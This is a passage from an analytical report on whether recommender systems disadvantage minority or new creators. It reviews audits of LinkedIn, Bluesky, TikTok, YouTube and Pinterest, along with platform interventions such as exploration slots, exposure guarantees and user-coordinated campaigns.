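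Several of the women also became interested in the test because their reach had dropped. In the same example, a woman whose reach has just fallen to half its usual level has a 25% chance of her reach quadrupling the following week, since it only has to rise to double its usual level. Daily reach is even less reliable than weekly reach, because one successful post can account for nearly all of a day's total. Anyone who joined a popular trend was also posting about something that many LinkedIn users wanted to read about that month.

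A fairer test would be easy to run. Each woman could flip a coin to decide which of two weeks to spend with the male setting, and write her posts as usual. With the variation assumed here, about 35 women would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 500, but a small group of volunteers could confirm effects as large as those in the table.

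Gallop and Evans's test avoids some of these problems because the posts had the same text and appeared at the same time. But it compares four people who differ in many ways besides gender. A long-standing account may have thousands of followers who no longer open LinkedIn, or who followed it for another subject. Dividing reach by followers also makes large accounts look worse. If a feed shows two posts to 3,000 people each, the reach is 100% for an author with 3,000 followers and 2% for one with 150,000. Gallop's post also did worse in absolute numbers, so dividing by followers can't explain the whole difference. However, her figure is for people and the men's are for impressions, which include repeat views.

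Low reach combined with high engagement, which some women took as a sign of suppression, can also occur without it. Nicole Ratcliffe told Rosseinsky that 10% to 20% of viewers engaged with her posts, but that LinkedIn showed the posts to only a few hundred people. The first people to see a post are often those who know its author best. A post seen only by them will have a higher engagement rate than one that also reaches thousands of strangers.

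### Bias without a gender signal

LinkedIn's denial could be true and women could still be at a disadvantage, because a ranker without data on gender can use a proxy, meaning something correlated with it.

LinkedIn's members are 57% men and 43% women, according to Rosseinsky. Suppose everybody posts equally often, and that 60% of men's posts but only 30% of women's use the assertive business language that Cornish asked ChatGPT to imitate. If the ranker has learned that such posts get more clicks and shows only those, women will get 27% of exposure. A woman will then gain nothing by changing her gender setting, but may gain a lot by rewriting her posts. LinkedIn's denial is therefore compatible with Cornish's result. It is compatible with Ranger's only if that result was due to chance or to something else that changed in those two weeks.

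There is some evidence that men's and women's profiles differ in the necessary ways. Quartz reported that LinkedIn analysed 141 million profiles of its US members and found that women listed 11% fewer skills than men and more often wrote short summaries. Men tended to emphasise senior positions and often left out junior ones. Jain says that LinkedIn does use members' positions, industries, networks and activity, and Hinchliffe points out that position and network can pass on men's existing advantage in business. LinkedIn's 2025 language model also received authors' names, which are a much better proxy for gender than any choice of verbs.

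None of this establishes that women's posts get less exposure. Even if they did, it would not be obvious what to call the cause. In the example, women write differently, readers prefer the men's style, and the ranker turns a modest preference into a large gap by showing only posts in that style. Malin Frithiofsson, who runs the Swedish firm Daya Ventures, took a similar view in the AFP report. She doubts that LinkedIn has a rule against women, but thinks bias can come from its data, from feedback loops and from norms about how a professional should sound.

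The value of LinkedIn's checks for bias depends on what the company compares. In the example, it will find no difference between men's and women's posts that use the same language, but it will find that men get twice as much total exposure per post. LinkedIn rebuilt its feed in 2026, so new tests wouldn't necessarily show how the 2025 version treated women.

### Identical posts on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed for others to use, makes it relatively easy to measure how often the same post does much better from one account than from another. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 public feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They then looked for posts with identical text that different people had published within two hours of each other.

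They found 64,853 such sets in 250 feeds. Most were headlines, greetings and fans' hashtags. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing. Large differences between identical posts are therefore common, and the four posts in Gallop and Evans's test could easily have differed as much for reasons unrelated to gender.

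Authors' history on the feed mattered more than their number of followers. When one author had appeared on the feed before and the other hadn't, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even newcomers with more followers than their rival ranked higher only 26% of the time. Wang and Singhal score a post in place r as 1/r and a missing post as 0. Newcomers' posts scored 0.061 lower, a difference about equal to the score for 16th place. None of the 304 post features the researchers tested, such as images and hashtags, explained the differences.

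This looks like cumulative advantage, which would hurt members of a minority as a group if they are more often new to a feed, although Wang and Singhal had no information about authors' gender or ethnicity. But the main hurdle seems to be getting onto the feed at all. The better-placed copy got 66% of its set's exposure on average. The average would be about the same if that copy got all of the exposure in the third of sets where the other was missing from the feed, and half in the rest. So when both copies got onto the feed, they seem to have done about equally well.

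Some Bluesky feeds accept posts only from approved accounts. An author who isn't approved will always be a "newcomer" to such a feed, even if the feed learns nothing from past engagement. Wang and Singhal acknowledge that they can't see how most of the feeds work and that something other than a feedback loop could explain the pattern. To show a feedback loop, they would have to find authors who got onto a feed by luck and check whether this raised the ranking of their later posts.

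### Half a million observations from 67 accounts

Audits with far more data than the LinkedIn experiments can still go wrong if researchers overestimate how much of that data is independent. Ibrahim and Girmay tested the claim that TikTok hides one side of political disputes. In April 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, for a total of 556,946 observations. The accounts were on opposing sides of three issues: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine.

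An analysis that treated every hourly reading as separate evidence showed a gap in reach so large that chance would produce it less than once in 10^140 tries. The gap disappeared when the analysis used one figure per account. The 67 accounts contributed about 8,300 readings each on average, but an account's readings mostly repeat the same fact. Counting a popular account 8,300 times doesn't make its popularity better evidence about the side it happens to be on.

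The side that seemed to suffer also had larger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic. Ibrahim and Girmay measured views per 1,000 followers, which tends to be lower for large accounts because TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow their creators. Many complaints from creators have the same weaknesses. A creator with 40 disappointing posts has evidence from only one account about how the platform treats people like them.

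The result doesn't prove equal treatment, because an audit of so few accounts could rule out only moderate or large differences. It also provides almost no evidence about immigration, since few of the accounts posted about it. Engagement per view did differ clearly. It was higher for the anti-Trump account in about 75% of possible pairings with a pro-Trump account, and for the pro-Palestinian account in about 82% of pairings with a pro-Israeli one. Ibrahim and Girmay attribute the perception of shadow bans to these more engaged audiences. But if TikTok's ranker rewards engagement, those accounts should have had greater reach, so equal reach could be a sign of mild suppression. Ibrahim and Girmay accept that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression, and that separating the effects of ranking from those of the audience would require TikTok's own logs.

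### Russian videos for Kyrgyz children

The best evidence that a ranker disadvantages a small group comes from YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyz speakers are a majority in the country but a tiny group on YouTube as a whole. Russian, which people needed for a good career in Soviet times, is still an official language. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) asked whether YouTube prioritizes content in Russian, the former colonial language. They call the audit "community-informed" because the question came from families. During eight months with 15 families in Bishkek, the capital, they heard parents and teachers blame YouTube for children's preference for Russian. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian.

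Researchers ran bots on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the browser's preferred language. Student assistants then labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no available software could identify spoken Kyrgyz.

| What the bots did | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the home page as new users | 232 visits in Bishkek, 232 in the village of Kochkor | As many Kyrgyz as Russian videos in Bishkek, and slightly more Russian ones in Kochkor (p = 0.057) |
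| Searched for popular terms | 59 children's and 85 adults' terms, as people typed them and in both languages | The odds of a Russian result were 1.5 times as high for children's terms, and the odds of a Kyrgyz one about an eighth as high |
| Watched ten videos of one type, then browsed for eight steps | 41 to 47 runs for each of four types of viewer | For viewers of Kyrgyz children's videos, the odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation fell by two thirds between the first step and the last |

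Audience choice explains part of what children see. Children typed 71% of their popular searches in Russian, compared with 31% for adults. But the difference between children's and adults' topics remained when the bots made equal numbers of searches in Russian and Kyrgyz. Even for words written the same way in both languages, such as "Minecraft", the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one.

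The browsing experiment is the most revealing. Bots that had watched Russian children's videos went on getting mostly Russian recommendations, and bots that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults went on getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. YouTube shifted away from the starting language only for bots that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos. By the eighth step, it was recommending them more English videos, and more videos without words, than Kyrgyz ones. One possible explanation is that YouTube gave more weight to the bots' apparent age than to their language, and so recommended what children elsewhere watch. A partly personalised ranker would do this with a small group whose tastes it hadn't learned well enough.

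The bots chose their path at random, so once a few other recommendations appeared, they would often follow them and weaken the signal from their first ten videos. A child who kept choosing Kyrgyz cartoons might have been recommended more Kyrgyz videos. In another test, there was no significant drop for bots that watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's ones. This suggests a longer history in Kyrgyz helps, although the two kinds of video may also have had separate effects.

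This probably puts Kyrgyz creators at a disadvantage if the benchmark is what people speak locally. In the region around Kochkor, 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers, yet new users there got at least as many Russian as Kyrgyz videos. Only 2.7% of the Russian videos featured people who appeared to be ethnically Kyrgyz, so these videos rarely benefited Kyrgyz creators working in Russian either. But if the benchmark is the share of all YouTube videos that are in Kyrgyz, a home page with as many Kyrgyz as Russian videos overrepresents Kyrgyz.

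Escher and colleagues reject the explanation that YouTube has too few Kyrgyz videos for children. Two channels alone had more than 1,300 hours of them, enough for an hour a day for almost four years. They add that if supply determined recommendations, most would be in English, the most common language on YouTube. These are good arguments against a simple shortage, but they don't rule out popularity as a cause. Russian cartoons may have far more viewers in Kyrgyzstan and neighbouring countries than Kyrgyz or English ones, and Escher and colleagues list popularity among the possible mechanisms.

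The audit shows that recommendations drift within a single session, but not that the gap widens as YouTube retrains. A feedback loop is plausible because children who see mostly Russian videos may come to prefer Russian and then search in it. To test that, researchers would have to follow real children, or at least repeat the audit over several years. The results may not apply in other countries. When Escher and colleagues tried the same approach in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran instead of videos in French.

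### The viewer's gender and the creator's

Another YouTube experiment studied the gender of viewers, though it is easy to mistake for evidence about female creators. For *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 160 bots, half of which behaved like stereotypical male viewers and half like stereotypical female ones. The "male" bots watched videos about cars, sports and gaming, while the "female" bots watched how-to, style and personal videos. A fifth of each bot's clicks went to news and politics.

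In the last 50 of 150 steps, political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations for the female-coded bots and 13.4% for the male-coded ones. The male-coded bots were recommended more about crime and defence, and the female-coded ones more about culture and international affairs. The experiment varied the viewer's behaviour and didn't compare videos by men and women, so it can't show whether female creators get less exposure.

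It is also unclear how much the result has to do with gender. YouTube could infer the bots' gender only from what they watched, and fans of car videos may see different news from fans of style videos regardless of gender. Tan and colleagues reproduced the differences in a simulation, but its recommender gave extra weight to users with the same gender label. The simulation shows that such a preference would be enough to separate the groups, but it doesn't show that YouTube has one.

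### How long an audit remains valid

Even a well-designed audit may soon be out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier bot experiments on the platform. The code for one of the two main studies was no longer available, and the code for the other lacked essential parts. TikTok had also changed, and about a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements and one in 20 was a live stream.

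Several findings also changed. Two bots that behaved identically saw feeds that were 35% alike in the original study but 10% alike in early 2025. The earlier studies had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the most influence. When they requested the bots' data from TikTok, however, most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok may have ignored those actions on its website, in which case the experiment couldn't measure their effect.

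The results also depended on how similarity was measured. When Mosnar and colleagues compared the full sets of hashtags on videos, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds from the same country. When they counted any shared hashtag as a match, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within a country.

If a second audit, a few years after the first, finds a larger visibility gap for minority creators, the increase alone doesn't show a feedback loop. The platform, its content or the measurement may have changed in the meantime. Escher and colleagues collected their search terms in May 2023, so their results may describe a version of YouTube's ranker that no longer exists.

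### Moderation

A creator's reach can drop suddenly for reasons unrelated to the ranker. Platforms can suspend an account, remove posts, or leave posts online but limit their distribution. When a platform limits distribution without telling the creator, people call it a shadow ban. From the outside, a shadow ban looks much like a low score from the ranker.

Most people who suspect a shadow ban have little evidence of one. In a US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, 44% of those who thought they had been shadow-banned inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account. Ibrahim and Girmay also describe repeated tests of about 25,000 US Twitter accounts, which found that shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that resembled bots.

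But some complaints have turned out to be justified. In 2019, after the German news site Netzpolitik reported on TikTok's moderation rules, the company admitted that it had limited the reach of disabled people and other users it considered likely targets of bullying. Moderators had deliberately reduced a minority's visibility, so a study of the ranker's predictions would have missed the cause.

Black creators' disputes with platforms have also often involved filters. In 2021, TikTok's service for matching creators with advertisers rejected profile descriptions containing phrases such as "Black Lives Matter". The company blamed a badly configured hate-speech filter. A year earlier, Black creators had sued YouTube, alleging that its automated systems restricted their videos and withheld advertising from them because of their race. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2023. He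 accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that the plaintiffs' comparisons of restricted and unrestricted videos didn't make it plausible that YouTube's algorithm had. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so it doesn't establish that YouTube treated the creators equally.

Researchers can sometimes distinguish moderation from ranking. A suspended account disappears for everyone, including its followers, while a low-ranked post stays on its author's profile. An account restriction usually affects all of the account's posts, whereas a ranker's scores vary between posts and viewers. A limit on how far one post can spread is harder to recognise without the platform's records.

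### What internal records could reveal

With the right records, a platform could find the source of a gap by counting each group's share at every stage between writing a post and receiving a like. Here is a hypothetical example:

| Stage | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Posts written | 40% |
| Posts left after moderation | 39% |
| Candidate posts retrieved for viewers' feeds | 30% |
| Posts shown | 29% |
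| Likes | 29% |

Most of the gap on this platform arises in the search for candidate posts. Moderation and the final ranking make little difference, and people like women's posts as often as men's once they see them. Outsiders usually see only the first and last rows, so they would have to guess at the rest. To look for a feedback loop, the platform could repeat the count after each retraining while keeping a random sample of users on the old model. If women's share fell only among users on the retrained models, retraining would be the likely cause.

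The result also depends on what the platform counts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) criticises a legal settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice. To measure whether different groups see certain advertisements, the settlement counts showings instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Similarly, two creators could each have 1,000 exposures even if one reached 1,000 people and the other reached the same 50 fans 20 times each.

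Platforms rarely share such records, partly because they contain personal data. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets researchers analyse them without seeing any individual's data. Auditors send their analysis to the platform, which runs it on its own computers and returns only totals, with a small amount of random noise added so that nobody can work out what any one person did. Outside auditors used the system to study 70 million events from LinkedIn's feed ranking and data from the video site Dailymotion.

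The published LinkedIn results cover industry but not gender. Technology, finance and law were two to three times as common among LinkedIn posts as among American workers. Because this compares posts with workers, it mainly shows who uses LinkedIn and posts there, although Wagh and colleagues present it as an example of uncovering algorithmic bias. A chronological feed could have the same imbalance.

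The auditors also had trouble writing analyses for data they couldn't see. LinkedIn gave them artificial data to practise on, but these followed a bell curve, while the real data had many extreme values. Some analyses that worked on the artificial data failed on the real data, and the auditors had to revise them several times. An audit of creators' exposure would probably face the same difficulty, since a few posts receive a very large share of the views. It would also need reliable information about creators' gender or ethnicity, which many members never give.

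## What happens when platforms or users intervene in the loop

A platform can test what causes a visibility gap by temporarily giving the less visible creators extra exposure. If a feedback loop sustains the gap, these creators should keep some of their gains after the boost ends, because the extra engagement will have entered the training data. If the audience simply prefers other creators, the gap should return.

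The newcomer who has a true click rate of 10% but got no clicks in ten showings would get about 20 clicks from another 200. Those clicks would justify continuing to show the newcomer's posts. But 200 more showings would not help the minority creators whose posts a pooled ranker correctly scored at 7.2%, compared with 10.8% for the majority's, because the results would only confirm the score.

A gain that outlasts a temporary boost is better evidence for a loop than a returning gap is against one. In the earlier retraining example, the rates at which viewers liked posts settled at 64.3% for the majority and 35.7% for the minority, and the loop caused almost a third of that gap. Suppose a temporary boost raised the minority's rate to 50%. After the boost ended, the next three retrainings would lower the rate to 40%, 37% and 36.1%, so most of the gain would soon disappear even though the loop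 was still operating.

### Reserved slots for new videos

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a three-month Google experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users, in which some feeds reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. The researchers randomly divided both the users and the videos into groups, and each group of users could see only its own set of videos. An ordinary A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users, couldn't have measured the effect on creators, because both groups would have drawn on the same videos and a video that took off in one group would soon have spread to the other.

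Once a video had collected a certain number of positive reactions, it lost access to the reserved slots and had to compete in the ordinary feed. The table counts only reactions received after that point.

| Positive reactions in the ordinary feed | Period | Increase in the number of videos that got this many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
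| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

Early exposure made a lasting difference, even among the biggest hits. Audience preference alone can't explain the difference, because the random division made the two sets of videos alike at the start. Some of the increase came about because creators responded to the slots by making more videos that succeeded. But the slots stayed open to each creator's next video, so the experiment doesn't show whether creators would have kept their gains if Google had removed the slots.

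*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a one-month Google experiment that reserved one recommendation slot for new or little-seen items. A model first found 50 such items that matched what the viewer had watched. Thompson sampling then drew a plausible click rate at random for each item and kept the ten highest. The ordinary ranker picked one of those ten.

This kind of exploration would help the newcomer with no clicks. Suppose the platform gives every newcomer an imaginary record of one click in 20 showings. After ten real showings without a click, the record is one in 30, or 3.3%. But the newcomer's random draw will still exceed an established rival's 5% about 23% of the time, so the newcomer still gets some showings. After another 50 showings without a click, the draw will exceed 5% less than 2% of the time, and the platform will have used only 60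 showings on a post that nobody clicked.

In the experiment, people spent 5.5% more time on the work of creators with few subscribers and 0.12% less time on the platform overall. Creators also uploaded more, and this effect was still growing when the month ended. The gain for small creators is modest. If they had 10% of viewing time before, they would have about 10.6% afterwards. This gain would narrow the gap between minority and majority creators only if minority creators are more often new or small.

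### Correcting the ranker's predictions

Reserving a slot in the feed leaves the rest of it unchanged. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader change at Pinterest, an image-sharing service with more than half a billion users, which has been revising every stage of its recommender since 2024. Its ranker relied heavily on how much engagement an item already had, so it predicted too little engagement for new items and too much for old ones. The engineers now hide some engagement figures at random during training, which makes the model depend more on the content. They also check the accuracy of predictions separately for new and old items.

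In addition, Pinterest adds a bonus to the scores of items with few showings:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × showings)

The constant α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. If β is 0.01, the bonus falls to half its initial size after 300 showings and to a tenth after 9,900.

On Pinterest's related-image pages, better inputs to the ranker raised engagement with little-seen items by 18.5%, and a separate pool of promising new items raised it by 16.9%. The bonus added only 3.1%, and a more sophisticated version another 5.3%. Much of the new items' disadvantage therefore seems to have come from how poorly the system handled them, and Pinterest could reduce it without showing people many items at random.

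The number of successful creators on Pinterest, meaning those whose share of engagement exceeded a set threshold, rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. Because this figure compares two years, other changes at Pinterest may have contributed to the rise. In controlled experiments, engagement with little-seen items was 13% to 37% higher, depending on the part of the site.

Two details of the system could work against a minority. Pinterest stops exploring an item once it is confident that the item's engagement rate is low. With a threshold of 8%, it would drop the minority posts, which 12% of minority viewers but only 7.2% of all viewers click on. Pinterest personalises the search for candidates before it measures engagement, which should make this less likely. Pinterest also bases its first estimates partly on sales and popularity outside the platform. This gives sellers who are successful elsewhere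 a head start, so cumulative advantage can carry over from one platform to another.

### The cost to viewers

Such measures may show people less relevant content. Google's loss of 0.12% of viewing time suggests that this does little harm in the short run, and some evidence points to a benefit later. In a four-week experiment in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Google hid a random selection of its videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. People seem to benefit from a larger choice of videos, although the experiment didn't test whether they benefit from any particular group's work.

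In an experiment, Pinterest hid all content created after the start date from one group of users and an equal amount of randomly chosen content from another. Showing new items reduced engagement at first but increased it in the long run.

However, these companies limit how much an intervention may reduce engagement, so the losses they publish are for fairly mild interventions. Pinterest also found that a technique for bringing the scores of new and old items closer together worked well for related images but made search results noticeably less relevant, so it had to use a weaker version for search.

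### Guaranteed exposure and creators who leave

Exploration gives creators a chance to prove themselves, but it can't help creators with small audiences if the ranker already estimates their appeal accurately. A platform could instead guarantee them some exposure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* illustrates the consequences with three creators and three groups of viewers. Each relevance score in the table represents the chance that a viewer likes a creator's work.

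| Viewers | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 20% | 90% | 10% |

Each viewer gets one recommendation. The best choice for viewers is to show Creator 1 to the two large groups and Creator 2 to Group 3, which produces 189 likes. Creator 1 then gets 200/210 of the exposure, Creator 2 gets 10/210 and Creator 3 gets none.

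Creators leave if they get too little exposure. The probability that a creator stays is

1 / (1 + e^(−100 × (exposure − 0.1)))

A creator with a tenth of all exposure has a 50% chance of staying, and one with 15% has a 99.3% chance. Creator 2, with 4.8%, has a 0.5% chance. Once Creator 2 leaves, Group 3's best remaining option is Creator 1, and the group's likes fall from nine to two. The ranker's predictions are perfect throughout, so the harm comes entirely from how exposure affects who stays.

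If the platform guarantees every creator 15% of exposure, each must get at least 31.5 showings. Creator 2 needs 21.5 more, and adding them in Group 2 loses the fewest likes, at half a like per showing. Creator 3 needs all 31.5, though no group prefers Creator 3's work, and each of those showings loses 0.9 likes. The total falls by 39 likes, or 21%, and almost three quarters of that loss comes from showing Creator 3's work.

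The paper instead proposes guaranteeing "opportunity", which is exposure divided by potential likes, the number a creator would get if everyone saw their work. Creator 2 has 59 potential likes and Creator 3 has one. A minimum of 0.534 showings per potential like gives Creator 2 the same 31.5 showings, but gives Creator 3 only about half a showing. Total likes now fall by about 11, or 6%.

Even with this better guarantee, viewers give fewer likes in total than if Creator 2 leaves, about 178 per round compared with 182. The guarantee helps Group 3, which keeps its nine likes, at the expense of Group 2. A platform would adopt it only if it cared about how likes are distributed or expected benefits outside the example. The guarantee would also have to be permanent. Viewers' tastes don't change in the example, so if it ended, Creator 2's exposure would drop straight back to 4.8%.

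An opportunity guarantee depends on good estimates of relevance, which unlucky newcomers lack. If the ranker predicts that nobody would like a creator's work, that creator's guaranteed minimum is zero. An equal minimum for everyone avoids this problem. It may also be preferable if Creator 3 is the only source of some viewpoint, or would improve with more support.

Platforms can reduce the drawbacks of either guarantee by meeting it over a week instead of in every feed. Suppose a platform promises a group of musicians 700 showings a week and has delivered 250 after three days, when an even pace would have delivered 300. It could add 0.0002 to their songs' scores for each missing showing, or 0.01 in all. The boost would first bring in songs that had almost scored high enough to be shown, and it would disappear once the musicians caught up. If fans of their genre mostly listen at weekends, the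 platform could set a lower target for weekdays.

### Friend suggestions that favour small groups

Link recommenders designed for fairness or diversity don't necessarily make minorities more visible. In *Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations*, Potka, Li and colleagues tested four such recommenders against Node2Vec and a new method, MinWalk. They used real networks, including Facebook friendships and Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress. In each of 30 rounds, every account accepted one suggestion and lost one existing link at random.

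The study used network structure to define the minority, which is unusual. An algorithm divided each network into clusters of closely connected accounts, and the smallest clusters, up to about 15% of the network, became the minority. Such a group might be a hobby club or a professional circle, and it has strong internal ties because the algorithm grouped accounts by their connections.

Three of the four fairness-aware methods often left this minority with well under 15% of the top tenth of accounts by PageRank, and did little better than Node2Vec. One of the three, FairWalk, explores the network by random walks and gives each group an equal chance of being visited next. This can make a difference only at accounts linked to both groups, and closely knit clusters have few of these.

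The fourth method, CrossWalk, steers its walks towards the boundaries between groups. On Facebook, it gave the 15% minority more than half of the top places, and the share was still rising after 30 rounds. MinWalk intervenes less. If a network of 1,000 accounts has a 15% minority but only five minority accounts in the top 100, MinWalk takes the ten lowest-ranked majority accounts in the top 100 and changes the weights of their links, so that random walks from them lead towards the minority more often. MinWalk usually kept the minority's share of the top places much closer to 15%, and links became less concentrated.

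Potka and colleagues warn that CrossWalk's results could provoke a backlash from the majority, but their simulated users accepted every suggestion. The study also didn't measure how relevant the suggestions were, so it is unknown whether CrossWalk made them less useful to users. An easy extension would be to switch the simulation back to Node2Vec after 30 rounds. If the minority stayed visible, the links formed under CrossWalk would be sustaining its position without further intervention.

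### Matching each person's taste for popular items

Another approach is to match the popularity of each user's recommendations to that of their past choices. SPREE, a method from Schirmer and colleagues, estimates whether the recommendations are more or less popular than those choices, then adjusts a transformer's internal state to bring the two closer.

SPREE reduced the mismatch by 4% to 16% on the four datasets tested, at settings that reduced accuracy by no more than 10%. On two datasets, accuracy hardly changed even at stronger settings, and on a third it improved slightly. But the average popularity of recommendations stayed about the same or rose slightly. Users with niche tastes got fewer hits and users with mainstream tastes got more.

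Pushing everyone towards less popular items lowered average popularity by up to 22% but more than doubled the mismatch on two datasets. A platform that wants to give unknown creators more exposure overall may therefore have to depart from its users' past choices. SPREE could still help those creators by showing their work to people who are more likely to want it.

### Users who coordinate

Users can also intervene without the platform's help. In 2020, TikTok users organised to engage with Black creators' videos, and readers on the platform have since done the same for marginalised authors. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

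They also explain why this could work, using a mathematical model of collaborative filtering that keeps only the strongest patterns in its data. Suppose 80 listeners like the same five hits and 20 others like the same five folk songs. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of listeners times the number of songs, which is 20 for the hits and 10 for the folk songs. If the system discards patterns weaker than 12, it recommends hits to everyone. Hit lovers who also play a folk song can strengthen the folk pattern enough for the system to keep it. If they do this too much, the system will start to recommend folk songs to them too.

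Fedorova and colleagues then tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list their books. They trained a language model on the records of more than 85,000 readers to pick two of four books for each reader. In the altered versions of the data, 80% of the readers of popular books added one of ten little-known books to their lists and engaged with earlier work by the ten authors.

When the alternatives were books by popular authors, the original model recommended the little-known books in only 47 of the 149 cases where a reader had chosen one. After the mildest version of the campaign, it did so in 145. These books already had an audience, but the original model usually did not recommend them to it. This supports the view that poor predictions, and not only preferences, keep some creators from being seen.

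Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, but this probably understates the harm. Ten books would rarely be among the four options for a typical reader, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the model would recommend them to people who don't want them. Participation of 80% is also far beyond what most campaigns could achieve, and each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work too. People who use bots to promote their own work could use the same technique, and a platform may find it hard to distinguish them from genuine campaigns.

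### Inequality in LinkedIn's product tests

Interventions aren't the only changes that affect inequality. Platforms constantly test new features, and most tests report only the average effect. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn added a measure of inequality to its A/B tests. They used the Atkinson index, which economists apply to incomes:

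1 − [average of x^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε)) / (average of x)

Here x is each member's result, such as the number of visits, and ε is how strongly the decision-maker dislikes inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two members make one visit and nine visits. The index is 0.2, so the decision-maker would accept 20% fewer total visits if both members made the same number. If a new feature changes the visits to zero and ten, the average stays at five, but the index rises to 0.5.

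Each month, a team at LinkedIn reviewed the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who ran them, who often had not intended those effects. LinkedIn cancelled one feature promotion that did no harm on average but made engagement more unequal. Instant notifications about new jobs helped poorly connected members most, because those members were less likely to hear about jobs from contacts. Faster pages also reduced inequality.

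Kahn (2020) reported in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* that product managers had to consider inequality in the reviews but could still go ahead with a change that increased it, such as one that helped influencers at the expense of less connected members. LinkedIn could compare men and women but lacked data on ethnicity and religion. Like the Gini coefficient, the index itself doesn't measure gaps between groups. Because these tests divided members but not posts, they were better suited to measuring what members did than how much exposure creators got.

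Saint-Jacques presented the method in *Responsible Design through Experimentation* at a conference in October 2020. It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses it. The company's more recent statements describe a different kind of audit.

### Which loops and biases remain untested

Researchers have proposed many other ways to reduce bias in recommenders, but few have tested them on a system that keeps learning. A survey of popularity bias found that 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) looked for studies that did retrain the model, in a simulation or a live test. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified, 22 of them about recommenders.

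Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks or accuracy. Four measured only fairness, and seven measured both, so most can't show how much performance is lost when fairness improves. Ten included a live test, but only three of those measured fairness. Those that measured fairness often used the Gini coefficient, which doesn't compare groups. Two of the measures in the review do compare groups: the difference in loans between men and women, and the position of the first woman in music recommendations. Both come from simulations. Stoecker and colleagues also cite a simulation of a social network in which interventions reduced bias at first but not in the long run.

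Most of the studies addressed representation bias, which arises when some items or people are scarce in the training data. Only four addressed historical bias, which is real-world inequality that the data accurately reflect, and all four addressed it alongside other biases. If homophily has already left minority creators with fewer followers, better sampling won't remove that disadvantage.

The review covers only one of the five loops that Pagan and colleagues distinguish, the one in which a model's choices determine its own training data. It therefore does not show how well these methods work when recommendations also change people's tastes or drive creators away, as in the example with three creators.
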